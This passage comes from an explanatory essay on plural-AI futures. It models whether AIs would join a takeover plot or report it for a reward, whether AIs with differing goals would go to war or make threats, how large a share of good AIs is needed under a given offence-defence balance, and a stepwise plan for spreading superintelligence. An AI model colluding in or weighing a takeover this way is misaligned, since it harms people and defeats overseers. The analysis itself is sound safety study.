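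Whether AIs would join a plot against people depends partly on what else they could get. Suppose an AI values continued obedience at 10, a successful takeover at 50 and a failed one at 0. It gains by joining any plot with more than a 20% chance of success. If people promise a reward worth 20 for reporting the plot, joining is the better choice only if the chance of success is over 40%. More AIs would help, because any of them could claim the reward. But the AI would need to want something that people could give it, and believe that people would keep their promise.

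Developers could make collusion harder by training AIs differently and limiting private communication between them. But Cotra thinks companies will probably train their AIs in broadly similar ways.

AIs that do not collude may fight. Dickens warns that superintelligent agents with different goals could go to war, or threaten to torture others to get what they want and then carry out the threat. A world with one unified AI would mostly avoid this risk, which some people who worry about extreme suffering may consider more important than the risk of extinction.

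### Attack, defence and the share of good AIs

Whether the good AIs could contain the bad ones depends on how many there are of each and on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Suppose all AIs are equally powerful, and it takes k good ones to contain one bad one. If a is the share that is good, containment works when

a > k/(1 + k).

If attack and defence are equally easy (k = 1), just over half of the AIs must be good. If attackers have a ninefold advantage, more than 90% must be good. If defence is easier and one good AI can contain four bad ones, roughly 20% is enough. In practice, each side's share of power is what matters, since one AI with a large data centre may have more power than a million on phones.

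Some attacks would leave no time to respond. If a single AI can release an unstoppable virus, people are safe only if every AI is good, and each extra AI adds to the risk.

A "good" AI in this calculation has to do more than obey its owner, so intent alignment alone would not be enough if people with very different intentions all had access. An AI that follows a terrorist's orders counts as an attacker, and one that protects only its owner may do nothing when somebody attacks a neighbour. A plural world would therefore need AIs that refuse to help with serious crimes, and enough AIs assigned to protect everyone.

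The balance also differs between kinds of attack. In computing, defenders can use AI to find and repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. AI already helps banks to block fraudulent payments within milliseconds and email companies to catch phishing, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025). Naam's argument is strongest here, because a hospital or water company cannot protect itself with AI that it isn't allowed to use. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and if AI finds 1,000 and defenders repair 99% of them, ten remain.

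Biology looks more worrying, because nobody can update the human immune system overnight. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* is optimistic even here, pointing out that biological weapons are difficult to make and pandemics are rare, but AI might make the weapons easier to make. *Locked Down* warns that AI companies are applying the methods that worked for software to the life sciences, and that today's most dangerous abilities will eventually be available in open models on ordinary computers unless someone intervenes. By then, better air filters, faster vaccines and checks on DNA orders could make an attack much less likely to succeed, but nobody has shown that these defences will be ready in time.

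### Spreading superintelligence in small steps

Dickens proposes a way to share superintelligence without trusting its first developer to give it away:

1. Give everyone an AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Build a slightly better model that could not defeat all the existing ones combined.
3. Give the better model to everyone, then repeat.

A developer that kept the new model for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, and would lose. How small the steps must be depends on who owns the computers. Suppose the developer has a share s of the world's computing power and its new model is g times as effective on each chip. Everyone else combined is still stronger if

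g < (1 − s)/s.

A developer with 20% of the computing power could safely build a model up to four times as effective as everyone else's. With 40%, the limit would be 1.5 times. A developer with more than half would already be stronger than everyone else combined, even without a better model.

Dickens gives the plan only a 1–10% chance of avoiding the problem of a developer keeping superintelligence for itself, and doubts that it would help if attack were easier than defence. The plan would also need progress to be slow enough to keep the steps small, which would require a binding international agreement, chip monitoring and a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who cheated. Dickens would rather use these tools to pause AI development, which seems less risky and no harder.

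Dickens's third step and Cotra's rule about selling internal models would both stop a developer from using a secret model to dominate everyone else, but they would also give attackers each new ability as soon as defenders got it. Developers could let hospitals, software companies and vaccine makers use a new model a few weeks before the public. But if capability were doubling every week, this would give those organisations a large lead over everyone else.
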